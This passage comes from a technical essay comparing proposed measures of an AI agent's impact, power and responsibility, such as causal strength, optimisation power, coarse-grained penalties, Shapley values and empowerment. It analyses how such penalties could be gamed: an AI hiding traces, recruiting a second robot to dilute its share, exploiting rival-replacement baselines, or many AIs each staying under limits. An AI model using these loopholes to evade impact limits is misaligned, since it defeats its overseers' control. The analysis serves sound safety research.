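A slightly older measure can do so as well. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) starts from the way hydrologists trace a river, by adding a dye that the water doesn't naturally contain and looking for it downstream. It defines the information flow from A to B as the mutual information between them when someone sets A from outside instead of merely observing it. One can also "impose" other variables, which means fixing them by intervention at the same time. The flow from the agent's switch to the lamp is 0 bits with nothing imposed, but 1 bit with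 the other switch imposed. The choice of what to impose therefore decides whether the answer is distributional or individual. For the direct effect of A on B, *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends imposing at least all of B's other direct causes.

Ay and Polani also show why intervention matters. Two machines each hold two bits that start out different. In the first, each bit copies the other's value at every step. In the second, each bit flips at every step regardless of the other. Both machines produce the same record, 01, 10, 01 and so on, so watching them can't reveal that the flow between the bits is 1 bit per step in the first machine and 0 in the second.

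Janzing and colleagues object that information flow fails when one cause determines another. Their example is equivalent to the agent with the sensor, which always matches the other switch. Setting the other switch also fixes this agent's action, so the action cannot vary and the information flow is 0, even though the lamp stays off only because of the agent. Causal strength is 1 bit here, because the lamp would light half the time after the cut.

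The table gives scores for four agents in the two-switch lamp example. In the total variation columns, the baseline is an agent that always leaves its switch down.

| Agent's rule | Total variation, lamp only | Total variation, lamp and other switch | Causal strength | Information flow, other switch imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always up | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
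| Tosses its own coin | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Matches the other switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second row shows a problem with using causal strength as a safety metric. An agent that always puts its switch up reverses the lamp every time compared with the baseline, but its causal strength is 0. This is because causal strength depends on how much the agent's behaviour varies, and this agent always does the same thing. In the original room, an agent that either smashes the vase or does nothing scores 1 bit if it smashes the vase half the time, 0.08 bits if it does so one time in a hundred, and 0 if it does so every time. Janzing and colleagues chose this deliberately. They say that they are not studying a change from a reference value to an active one, which is the change that a comparison with the agent's absence requires.

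*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) criticizes causal strength on related grounds. It argues that a measure should answer an easily interpreted causal question, and proposes measuring the effect of specific values of X instead. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) adds that causal strength is an average, which hides how much influence differs from one occasion to the next. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this by calculating actions' influence on each object separately in each state. If the agent in the room picks one of its three actions at random, its influence is about 0.92 bits on an intact vase and 0 on a broken one. Its influence on the lamp is also about 0.92 bits, so even the state-by-state version gives the lamp and the intact vase the same score.

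Causal strength also depends on how many parts the description has. Janzing and colleagues show that if n variables each copy one fair random bit, the arrows from that bit have a total strength of n bits. A vase described as forty fragments would therefore count forty times. Redundancy can instead make influence look smaller than it is. If three wires carry the same signal to a device that follows the majority, cutting any one has no effect, but cutting all three has an effect of 1 bit. Someone who checked only one wire at a time would conclude that the signal had no influence.

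### Distance along an order of preference

A distance counts change in every direction equally. Optimisation power counts only change towards what the agent prefers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and asks what fraction of them are at least as good as the one it got. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates this with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent didn't act:

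optimisation power of x = −log₂ P_default(an outcome at least as good as x)

Getting the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because the default chance of doing at least that well is 2/8. An agent that wants the tottering vase broken and smashes it exerts about 1.7 bits. This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the agent has moved all the probability onto the outcome it wanted. The score for an action with uncertain results is the average score over its possible outcomes.

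Unlike the distances, this average isn't zero for an agent that does nothing. Suppose an agent wants the two-switch lamp off but can't see the other switch. Half the time the lamp is off by luck, which counts as 1 bit, and half the time it is on, which counts as 0. The agent averages half a bit even if it never touches its switch. With the sensor, it gets 1 bit every time.

A more serious problem for safety is that optimisation power measures how well an agent achieved its goal, and is nearly useless for finding out what else the agent changed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't come up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's whole energy output) to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. Its optimisation power is still at most about 1 bit, because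 there was an even chance of tails anyway.

The measure also requires knowing the agent's preferences. Yudkowsky suggests inferring them from part of the evidence and using them to predict the rest. There is no comparable method for constructing the default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default has to reflect the agent's surroundings. The commenter argues that constructing the default is basically the whole problem. This is the baseline problem again, but harder, because the default needs a probability for every outcome.

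Ranking outcomes also ignores how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include this by using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, so a sound measure shouldn't depend on them. One attempt measures every outcome relative to the worst, but then adding a terrible outcome that can't happen changes the score. Another yields "bits" that are just units of expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the agent's apparent power, even though its preferences stay the same.

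### The furthest an agent could push the world

Every score so far belongs to a particular action or policy, so all of them measure the difference made. Oberman turns one of them into a measure of control by taking a maximum. The definition first summarizes a whole future by the share of time that the process spends in each combination of state and action. Step t has a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ, so that earlier steps count for more. Call this summary f. The agent's power is then:

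max over all policies π of TV(f under π, f without the agent)

For an adviser, "without the agent" means that the person carries on as they would have done alone, and a policy is a rule for choosing messages. (Oberman writes a supremum, which allows for a maximum that policies can only approach.)

The same formula works in the original room, and is easiest to follow if f covers only states. If the agent does nothing, the room stays in the starting state. If the agent switches the lamp on at once and leaves it on, then with γ = 0.9 the starting state has a weight of 0.1, and the total variation distance is 0.9. No policy can give a larger distance, because every policy begins in the starting state. An agent that never acts therefore makes a difference of 0, but its power is still 0.9.

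Taking the maximum changes the question because the formula now depends on the set of policies the agent could follow, not the one it actually follows. Oberman connects this with the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1957 defined one person's power over another as the ability to make the other act differently than they otherwise would have. What they would otherwise have done is the baseline, and "ability" corresponds to the maximum.

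The set of possible policies must then be chosen as carefully as the baseline. With the two-switch lamp, an agent that can't see the other switch has no power over the odds of the lamp being on. Adding the sensor raises its power at each toss to 0.5, even if the agent never uses the sensor.

Like total variation itself, the maximum ignores how much the outcomes differ. In the room, an agent that controls the lamp already scores 0.9, and adding a vase it can smash or a button that cuts off a city's power does not raise the score. The definition is more informative for Oberman's adviser, which has only partial influence over the person. If the person follows advice 5% of the time, one message can shift the distribution over their next action and its result by at most 0.05, and this limit rises as they come to rely on the advice. The definition counts the power to do harm as much as the power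 to help, which Oberman defends as correct for a measure of threat.

A maximum is much harder to measure than a difference. Overseers can estimate the difference an agent makes by running the agent and the baseline many times in a simulation. To find its power, they would have to search through policies, including ones that training has never produced. If the largest difference they find is 0.2, the true maximum is at least 0.2 and might be far higher.

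Mutual information can also be maximized over all the ways of choosing X. The maximum is the channel capacity, on which empowerment is based. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as factual influence and channel capacity as potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of values that X rarely takes are hard to estimate from data. That reason matters less in AI safety, where people often worry about an action that the agent has never taken.

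## How can a measure ignore effects that every action has?

If a description of the world includes every air molecule, nearly every action gets the maximum score, because physical effects spread. When the agent toggles the lamp, the bulb warms the air around it, and that air disturbs the air outside. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in it grow, which is known as the butterfly effect. If a difference doubled every day, it would grow from a millionth the size of a weather system to full size in 20 days. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger could change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds. The child would then have different genes and would change the future in turn.

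Armstrong and Levinstein show that scores can reach the maximum even without chaos. Let X be the event that the AI's start signal arrives. X has probability 1 in the worlds where the AI runs and probability 0 in the baseline, so X alone raises the total variation distance to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the baseline from the actual world is infinite because it includes the term 1 × log₂(1/0). Both measures therefore give an AI that runs for a year without doing anything the same score as one that takes over the planet.

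### Billions of coarse variables

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's four remedies describes each world w by a long list of measurements, V_w, and treats worlds with the same list as identical. This is coarse-graining. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would want millions or billions of these. The impact is the largest change in the probability of any one list:

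R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The variables can be unimportant in themselves. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them, and each extra variable makes it harder for the AI to avoid disturbing any. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates the probabilities. But the designer must leave out variables that are too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use. A whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

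Because the formula considers one list at a time, it misses an AI that moves the world to a wide range of new outcomes, although it detects one that steers the world to one particular outcome. Suppose that a million lists are equally likely without the AI, and a different million are equally likely with it. The total variation distance between the two futures is 1, but no single list has changed in probability by more than a millionth, so R is 0.000001. Using total variation over the same lists would avoid this problem.

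The formula also ignores chance differences between the two worlds because it compares probabilities. If a storm is a fair coin flip with or without the AI, its probability is 0.5 in both cases and the AI has no measured effect on it. Naiff and Goel restate the measure as the expected difference between the variables' values in the two worlds. Two independent simulations of the storm have different outcomes half the time, so under this version even an AI that does nothing has a measured effect of 0.5.

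In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna said that the description should be as coarse as possible while still separating worlds that people value differently. If somebody prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can leave out the positions of molecules. She hoped to borrow the features that a household robot's neural network learns while doing its tasks, though she hadn't tried this. Lindner and colleagues see two difficulties. Chaos also affects coarse variables, such as next month's weather, and an advanced AI may predict better if it changes its own features, in which case the designer would no longer control the level of detail.

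Daniel Filan, in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, describes an AI that has to cool a data centre and will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does. In one case, it could start an ice age, which would show up in average temperatures. In another, it could send hurricanes to industrial countries to stop them emitting greenhouse gases. Counting hurricanes wouldn't detect this change because the total stays the same, and tracking every hurricane's path wouldn't help because the paths change whatever the AI does. A variable for hurricane damage to cities would detect the change, but only if the designer thought to include it.

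### Importance, traces and shapes

Another remedy considers how much it would matter to know whether the AI was switched on. The designer picks a large set U of utility functions and a set F of facts that could be true with or without the AI. The impact is:

R = max over u in U and S ⊂ F of |E(u | S, X) − E(u | S, ¬X)|

An AI has low impact if learning X barely changes the expected value of any function, whatever else one knows. Taking other facts into account helps detect influence that depends on circumstances, such as the position of the other switch in the two-switch lamp.

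Suppose one function gives 1 point for an intact vase and another gives 0.01 for a lit lamp. Smashing the vase then scores 1 and toggling the lamp scores 0.01. Multiplying the lamp function by a thousand reverses the ranking, so the designer has to choose the scale of each function as well as the set. A change that no function in the set values will score 0. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, could pick functions that probably cover what people care about. But people would then have to trust an AI with the choice on which the measure depends. (Later work on attainable utility uses learned or random sets instead.)

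A third remedy looks for traces. If a nineteenth-century Londoner left no record at all, so that nobody today can tell whether they existed, they probably had little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner examining the world some time after the AI starts, perhaps 50 years. With all the data, this reasoner might always detect the AI, so they measure the fraction ρ of the data, chosen at random, that it would need:

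R = the smallest ρ at which the expected value of P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b), or of its inverse, exceeds 10

Here g^ρ is the sampled data and b is background knowledge from before the AI started. Suppose there are 1,000 independent records. If each is twice as likely given the AI, the reasoner needs only four (2⁴ = 16), so R is 0.004. If each is only 1% more likely, the reasoner needs 232, so R is 0.232. R rises as impact falls, so a penalty would have to use something like 1 − R.

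The designer chooses the date and the threshold of 10, but the larger problem is that an effect can be easy to detect without being important, or important without being easy to detect. An AI that carves its name on a rock leaves obvious evidence but does no harm. If another AI raises the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 5% and leaves no other trace, the expected ratio is only about 1.16, far below the threshold. Penalizing traces also rewards an AI for hiding what it did.

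The most abstract remedy compares only the shapes of the two distributions, using summaries such as means, variances and peaks. An AI that optimizes the world for its goal would concentrate probability that, without a powerful AI, is spread over many possible futures. The designer has to choose the summaries and a distance between worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI might optimize the world and still produce a distribution of the right shape. Some summaries also miss large changes in probability. For example, if an AI raises the chance of a broken vase from 10% to 90%, the entropy stays at 0.47 bits because the probabilities of a broken and an intact vase have only swapped.

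They also consider bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures that can't become infinite, but leave open whether any would work. One of the simplest adds up the squared differences in probability. It gives only 0.000002 for the two separate sets of a million outcomes, so a bounded measure can still be useless.

### A breakfast that swings an election

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on election day. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. The breakfast had a large effect, but they wouldn't call it high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. They want a measure to count only changes that one could predict. If nobody can tell how breakfast will affect the vote, Alice's chance of winning is 50% with either breakfast,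 so the difference is 0.

The answer depends on whose probabilities one uses. An AI that can predict the voter's reaction gives Alice a 100% chance after apricots and 0% after biscuits, so the same breakfast scores 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this dependence as an advantage, since an AI that predicts poorly will find it easier to have a low impact. Lindner and colleagues treat it as a problem. As AIs get better at prediction, they can foresee more of what used to be noise, until the penalty discourages every action. Making an AI worse at prediction would not solve this, because it must predict the harm it might do in order to avoid it.

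Using the AI's own probabilities still makes sense because an AI can't aim for an effect it can't predict. If it unknowingly influences 1,000 close elections, it will help each side about equally, but if it can foresee the results, it can decide all 1,000, and a measure based on its own predictions will count those effects. The penalty becomes unsafe if it uses a weaker model than the one the AI plans with, because it will then treat intended effects as noise.

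Filan doubts that the breakfast should count as low impact, because an AI free to affect many close calls could have a lot of control over important features of the world. In a variant, the voter changes sides only after eating a "mega-breakfast" that no one but the AI can cook. Filan's instinct is that the AI should make an ordinary breakfast, which suggests that in the original case the AI should serve whatever the voter would have eaten without it.

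Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that both ignoring and penalizing butterfly effects cause trouble. If the penalty ignores them, an AI can use them deliberately. If it includes them, an AI might, for instance, take control of the weather so that its later actions disturb the weather less. She would prefer AIs not to cause butterfly effects, even beneficial ones, because people couldn't follow the AI's reasoning. She thought training AIs to act in ways people understand might reduce the problem, but she wasn't sure, and she knew of no good definition of a butterfly effect.

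### Averaging over outside disturbances

Lindner and colleagues propose a measure that depends less on how well the AI predicts. It compares p(s | A), the probability of a state s given the agent's actions A, with p(s | B), its probability given the baseline's actions B, averaging both over every disturbance that the agent didn't cause. Existing penalties usually compare what happened with one particular course of events in which the agent did nothing, and in a chaotic world any two courses diverge. But outside disturbances would have changed the weather unpredictably anyway, so with the averaged probabilities, toggling the lamp doesn't change the chance of a storm next month.

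In 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned this into a working penalty. Oberman's 2026 measure also averages over chance, but it concerns a person taking advice rather than an agent in a chaotic environment.

The proposal has a loophole because A is a fixed list of actions, so the comparison leaves out why the agent chose them. Suppose the agent can read the voter's mood and serves whichever breakfast will elect Alice. Averaged over all moods, apricots and biscuits each give her a 50% chance, so the score is 0 even though the agent decided the election. The mood plays the same role as the lamp's second switch. Comparing whole policies would close the loophole, because this agent's policy elects Alice every time.

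Averaging can also hide interference with people. In an example Krakovna gave on AXRP, there is a 10% chance that someone will walk in and eat the sushi. The agent should let them eat it if they come and leave it alone if they don't. Suppose instead that it hides the sushi whenever the person comes and throws it away on one in nine of the other days. The sushi is gone on 10% of days, as it would be if the agent had done nothing, but the person never gets to eat it.

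Krakovna would therefore compare the agent's behaviour with what would have happened on that particular day. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) prove that their method gives no incentive for interference, but only in deterministic environments, where each action has exactly one possible result. In a simulation with chance events, one can fix the random seed, the number that determines those events, so that the same visitor arrives in both runs. The real world has no seed to fix, as Krakovna acknowledged. Even with a fixed seed, chaos would make the two runs diverge after the agent's slightest movement. A designer would have to average over the weather but not over people's decisions, and would need a way to separate the two.

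### Options in a world that never repeats

One reply to the butterfly objection is to compare the agent's options instead of states of the world. In a chaotic world no exact state recurs, so the agent can't return to an earlier one whatever it does. But it can still keep a vase intact, whatever the weather. Suppose the description of the lamp-and-vase room includes every air molecule. After toggling the lamp, the agent can still reach some state with the lamp off and the vase intact, even though the molecules will be in different places. It can't reach any such state after smashing the vase.

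Krakovna said on AXRP that she would be surprised if the best measure of impact didn't involve options in some way, and she was more confident of this than of any existing baseline. But the options have to be defined in terms of things like vases. If each option is a particular arrangement of air molecules, toggling the lamp removes about as many options as smashing the vase. Options therefore stay stable in a chaotic world only if they are coarse-grained.

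### When no penalty weight is safe

If butterfly effects push every impact score to the maximum, there may be no good value for β, the weight of an impact penalty. Suppose a careful plan earns 6 points with an impact of 0.1, and a reckless plan earns 9 points with an impact of 0.8. The agent chooses the careful plan if β is between about 4.3 and 60. Above that range it does nothing, and below it the agent chooses the reckless plan. A designer who starts at 1,000 and keeps halving β will reach the safe range at about 31, but one who subtracts 100 each time will go from 100 to 0 and miss it. If butterfly effects raise both impacts to the maximum of 1, the agent does nothing while β is above 9 and chooses the reckless plan once β falls below 9, so no weight makes it choose the careful plan.

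Armstrong and Levinstein fear there may be no safe range even with a good measure. If people can tell that the AI did something, they will report and discuss it, which might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. An AI that foresees these effects must either do nothing or have a large impact. Naiff and Goel add that people lowering β might not notice that they had left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they can't.

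Results in simple test worlds are more encouraging. Krakovna reported on AXRP that a range of weights worked in a world where the agent must push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent earn its full task reward. With exact calculations and a do-nothing baseline, the agent then caused no side effects or interference in any world small enough for the method to run. None of these worlds was chaotic, though, so the experiments don't cover the case in which the safe range of weights disappears.

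Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the effects that people want, so that a low-impact AI can still do useful work. If the AI's job is to send a message O, the measure compares P(V_w | X, O) with P(V_w | ¬X, O). A random generator makes O possible in the baseline too. The penalty then covers all of the AI's influence except what it has through the message, which could itself be dangerous.

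To reduce that danger, they would condition on a later announcement that the advice was good. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and the baseline replaces its recommendation with a random pick. The announcement comes if the chosen stock beats all the others. The AI can then pick the best stock without penalty, because a random pick would also have succeeded one time in a thousand. But the AI is still penalized if the rest of the world differs from how it would look after a lucky guess.

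## What if someone else would have done the same?

Butterfly effects can push every agent's score to the maximum, but an agent can also score zero for a change it caused if another agent would have caused the same change. Suppose two robots in the lamp-and-vase room smash the vase with hammers in the same step. If either robot had been missing, the other would still have smashed the vase, so each robot's baseline contains the same broken vase as the actual world. The total variation distance is 0 for both, the same as for a robot that stood still.

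Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines ten people who each copy the language model GPT-2 and publish it, where a single copy is enough to do 10 million units of damage. If any one of them had not published, the other nine still would have, and the damage would have been the same. Each person therefore makes a difference of 0, and the ten differences add up to 0.

### Two hammers, or one hammer and a spare

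Philosophers call the case of the two hammers overdetermination, because two causes act and either would have been enough. In preemption, one cause acts while a backup stands ready. For example, one robot smashes the vase while another watches, ready to smash it if the first doesn't. In both cases, the vase would still break if either robot were removed.

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) starts from the idea that an event is a cause if its effect would not have happened without it. Preempting causes fail this test because a backup would have produced the same effect, so Lewis also counted causes that lead to the effect through a chain of such dependences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins, A and B, who take aim at a dictator. B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger, but would have killed the dictator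 if A had not fired. Once A's bullet is in the air, however, B has already stood down. The death therefore depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A, while no such chain leads back to B.

A chain of dependence doesn't help if the backup cause is already under way. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so no link in the chain makes a difference to whether the bottle breaks. Lewis set overdetermination aside because he had no firm opinion about the right answer.

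Describing the result in more detail makes it depend on Suzy, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle slightly later and scattered the glass differently. But Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, points out that at this level of detail almost everything counts as a cause, including the gravity of a distant planet. The air molecules raised the same problem. Redundant agents score 0 when the result is described coarsely, but every agent gets the maximum score once the description is detailed enough.

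Lewis later proposed altering the cause instead of removing it. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck, the bottle would have shattered differently, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. This also handles the case where a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the senior officer, since only a change to the major's order would change what the soldiers do. However, if Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have arrived first, so someone has to decide which alterations are too remote to count.

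A backup can matter even if it never acts. Lewis retells a story about a neuroscientist who reads Jones's brain and will take it over if Jones is about to do anything the neuroscientist doesn't want. Jones happens to do what the neuroscientist wants, so she doesn't intervene. The difference she makes is 0, but she has complete control over what Jones does.

### Sharing out the result

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a result among everybody involved. Let v(S) be the value of the outcome if only the agents in group S are present. Add the agents one at a time, record how much each one changes the value on arrival, and average over every possible order:

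Shapley value of agent i = average over all orders of [v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i)]

Let v be 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't. With two hammers, the first robot to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each robot comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Suppose instead that the vase is so heavy that it takes both robots to push it over. The first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each again gets 1/2. Removing either robot in this case changes v by 1, so the two differences add up to 2, twice the actual damage.

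Shapley values add up to the total impact, and equivalent agents get equal shares. Sempere's ten publishers therefore get −1 million each. Newton and Leibniz, who would each have invented calculus without the other, get half the credit each instead of none.

But giving 1/2 in both cases hides a difference that matters for safety. If it takes both robots to break the vase, an overseer can save it by switching off either one. If either robot can break it alone, the overseer has to switch off both.

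The Shapley value also treats a backup like an agent that acted. In Sempere's example, a charity promotes iodized salt, and another organisation would have done so if the charity had never existed. The charity gets half the credit, and the other half goes to the organisation that did nothing.

### Counting votes

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures an agent's responsibility by how much else would have to change before the agent's action became decisive. If the smallest number of changes is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). An action that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side is decisive and has a degree of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal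 Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

The table applies three of these measures to the two robots.

| What happens | Removing one robot | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both smash the vase, and either blow is enough | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both push the vase, and it takes both | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
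| One smashes the vase while the other stands ready | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1 or 1/2 for the one that acts, 0 for the backup |

The bottom row has two possible answers because the degree depends on which imaginary situations we allow. If the backup may stay idle even when the first robot holds back, the first robot is decisive without any change to the situation, so its degree is 1. If the backup always does its job, we must first suppose that it wasn't ready, and that one change makes the degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two answers for Suzy, depending on whether Billy's perfectly aimed rock may miss.

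An overseer can act on this measure, unlike the Shapley value. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a component with a degree of 1/3 has enough redundancy around it for the system to survive two failures. If the result is harmful, a degree of 1/3 means that stopping this agent will prevent it only if two other things change first.

The measure counts changes regardless of how large or likely they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame (2014)* describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote on the same side. If the large voter can split the 1,000 votes, that one change is enough to make the small voter decisive, so the small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

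Chockler and Halpern account for uncertainty with a separate measure, blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given its beliefs before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain of having a blank would have no blame. A penalty on blame would therefore reward an AI for remaining ignorant, unless the designer based blame on what the AI should have known, as a court might.

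The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter could be decisive, before anybody votes. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, applied this kind of analysis to the US Electoral College. With 11 voters and majority rule, the other ten can vote in 1,024 ways, of which 252 are 5–5 ties, so each voter is decisive in about 25% of cases. The Shapley value for the same election is 1/11, or about 9%. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains that the two differ because the Banzhaf index counts the ways a voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley value counts the orders of support in which the voter is pivotal.

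A voter's power in this sense can be very different from their share of the votes. If three voters hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs 51, the voters with 49 and 1 are each decisive in one of the four ways the other two can vote.

The Banzhaf index measures the control available to a voter, because it depends on the voting rule and not on how anyone voted. It also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. But if the ten other voters are copies of one AI that always vote alike, they never tie, so the eleventh voter is never decisive.

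### Who goes on the list?

Removing an agent requires imagining one other world, while the Shapley value requires one for every possible group of agents. For 30 agents, that is over a billion worlds, each with its own baseline problem. In practice, people estimate the Shapley value from a sample of groups or orderings of agents. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference (2025)*, which concerns Shapley values for explaining predictions, notes a vast literature on how to estimate them and which value function v to use.

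The answer also depends on who counts as one agent. In an example Sempere invented, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination programme. If the government is one agent, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If the government is ten agencies, all of them essential, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though only the way of counting agents has changed. An AI that is penalised for its own share could exploit this by bringing in a second robot that could also smash the vase, which would cut the AI's share from 1 to 1/2.

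Degrees of responsibility require a list of the other agents and everything each might have done. A bad list can give someone credit for averting a threat that didn't exist. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the would-be killer has had a change of heart and the coffee contains no poison. "No poison" and "antidote" are each enough for survival, so the case has the same structure as the two hammers, and the bodyguard gets a degree of 1/2. Some philosophers would compare the action with what other people normally do, but it is hard to define "normal" clearly enough to settle every case.

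Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the problem is one of principle, because the strategy counterfactual accounts use for overdetermination and preemption gives wrong answers in other cases, such as switches. Suppose an agent only chooses which of two robots will smash the vase. The vase breaks either way, so the choice doesn't seem to have caused the damage. But if we hold the unused robot idle, as the strategy does for preemption, choosing that robot would have left the vase intact, so the choice gets a degree of 1.

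### When the operators would try again

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that their baseline may also contain the AI, because if its start signal failed, the operators would probably just switch it on again. Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that they would do so the next day, and that the AI takes over the planet whenever it runs. The chance of a takeover is then 1 if the signal arrives and 0.95 if it fails. If the description of the world ignores the one-day delay, the takeover scores only 0.05, compared with 0.7 for smashing the tottering vase, which had a 0.3 chance of falling anyway.

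Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the AI to disregard later attempts to start it, but they leave the details to other work. The same problem arises if a rival company would deploy a similar system. A designer could exclude every replacement from the baseline, but would then have to decide how similar a system must be to count as a replacement.

Whether to exclude replacements depends on what the score is used for. A company deciding whether to launch an AI may want to know what its launch would change, which may be very little if a rival would launch the same AI tomorrow. That should not reassure an overseer who wants to know whether the AI is dangerous. Using such a score as a penalty would be even worse, because the AI could do, without penalty, any harm that somebody else was about to do anyway.

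### Many small influences

Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many AIs could each have a low impact and still have a large impact together. Suppose 200 AIs each take 0.5% of a river's flow. If the damage is proportional to the water taken, each AI correctly scores 0.005 and stays under a limit of 0.01. Together they drain the river, because the limit applies to each score separately and not to the total.

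Even adding up the AIs' individual scores fails if the damage has a threshold. Suppose all the fish die once half the water is gone. Removing one AI saves no fish, so every AI scores 0. The Shapley value gives each AI 1/200. The degree of responsibility is 1/101, because 100 other AIs would have to stop before one more could save the fish. All three scores are below the limit of 0.01. The score reaches 1 only if at least 101 of the AIs are removed together, which requires deciding in advance to treat them as one group.

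Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. They call this a patch for one particular problem and don't claim to have ruled out others. Indifference could stop AIs from relying on one another to get around their limits. It seems less likely to save the river, because an AI that ignores the other 199 still finds that its own 0.5% is harmless.

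### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein also use this gap deliberately, to get a large benefit from AIs that are each meant to have a low impact. In their example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's goal is to give the correct horizontal coordinate, and Bob's is to give the vertical one. Each has its own start signal with a small chance of failing, and each cares only about what happens if the other never starts.

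Suppose each signal fails one time in a thousand. Alice is almost certain that Bob is running, but she plans only for the case in which he isn't, where the laser lacks a vertical coordinate and misses whatever she does. Giving the correct horizontal coordinate therefore achieves her goal with almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way, so when both start, which happens 99.8% of the time, the laser has both coordinates and hits the asteroid. Neither AI has a reason to do anything drastic, such as escaping, because that would have a large impact even if the other were off.

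The arrangement works only while the AIs can't observe each other. If they were robots that could walk around, Alice would see Bob moving but have to act as if he were off. She might invent elaborate explanations, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour to become undefined.

They consider having each AI work out a general idea of low impact assuming the other is off, then build a helper that follows the same idea when both are on. But a rule such as "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" also has a low impact when the other AI is off. They know of no easy way to exclude artificial rules like this. The original design has a related weakness, because each AI's measure of its impact misses harm that requires both AIs, just as it misses the rescue.

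## Does empowerment measure influence?

Most of the scores for the two robots depended on what would have happened if one of them had been missing. Empowerment instead measures an agent's control by how many different outcomes it could choose between while the rest of the world, including other agents, carries on around it. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a drive for animals and robots with no particular task, and summed it up as advice to "keep your options open".

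They treat the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by carrying out a sequence of n actions, then tries to read the message back from its own sensors. Anything that makes different sequences look alike, such as noise or a wall in the way, reduces how much gets through. The agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information it can carry:

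empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last action, and p assigns a probability to every possible sequence of actions.

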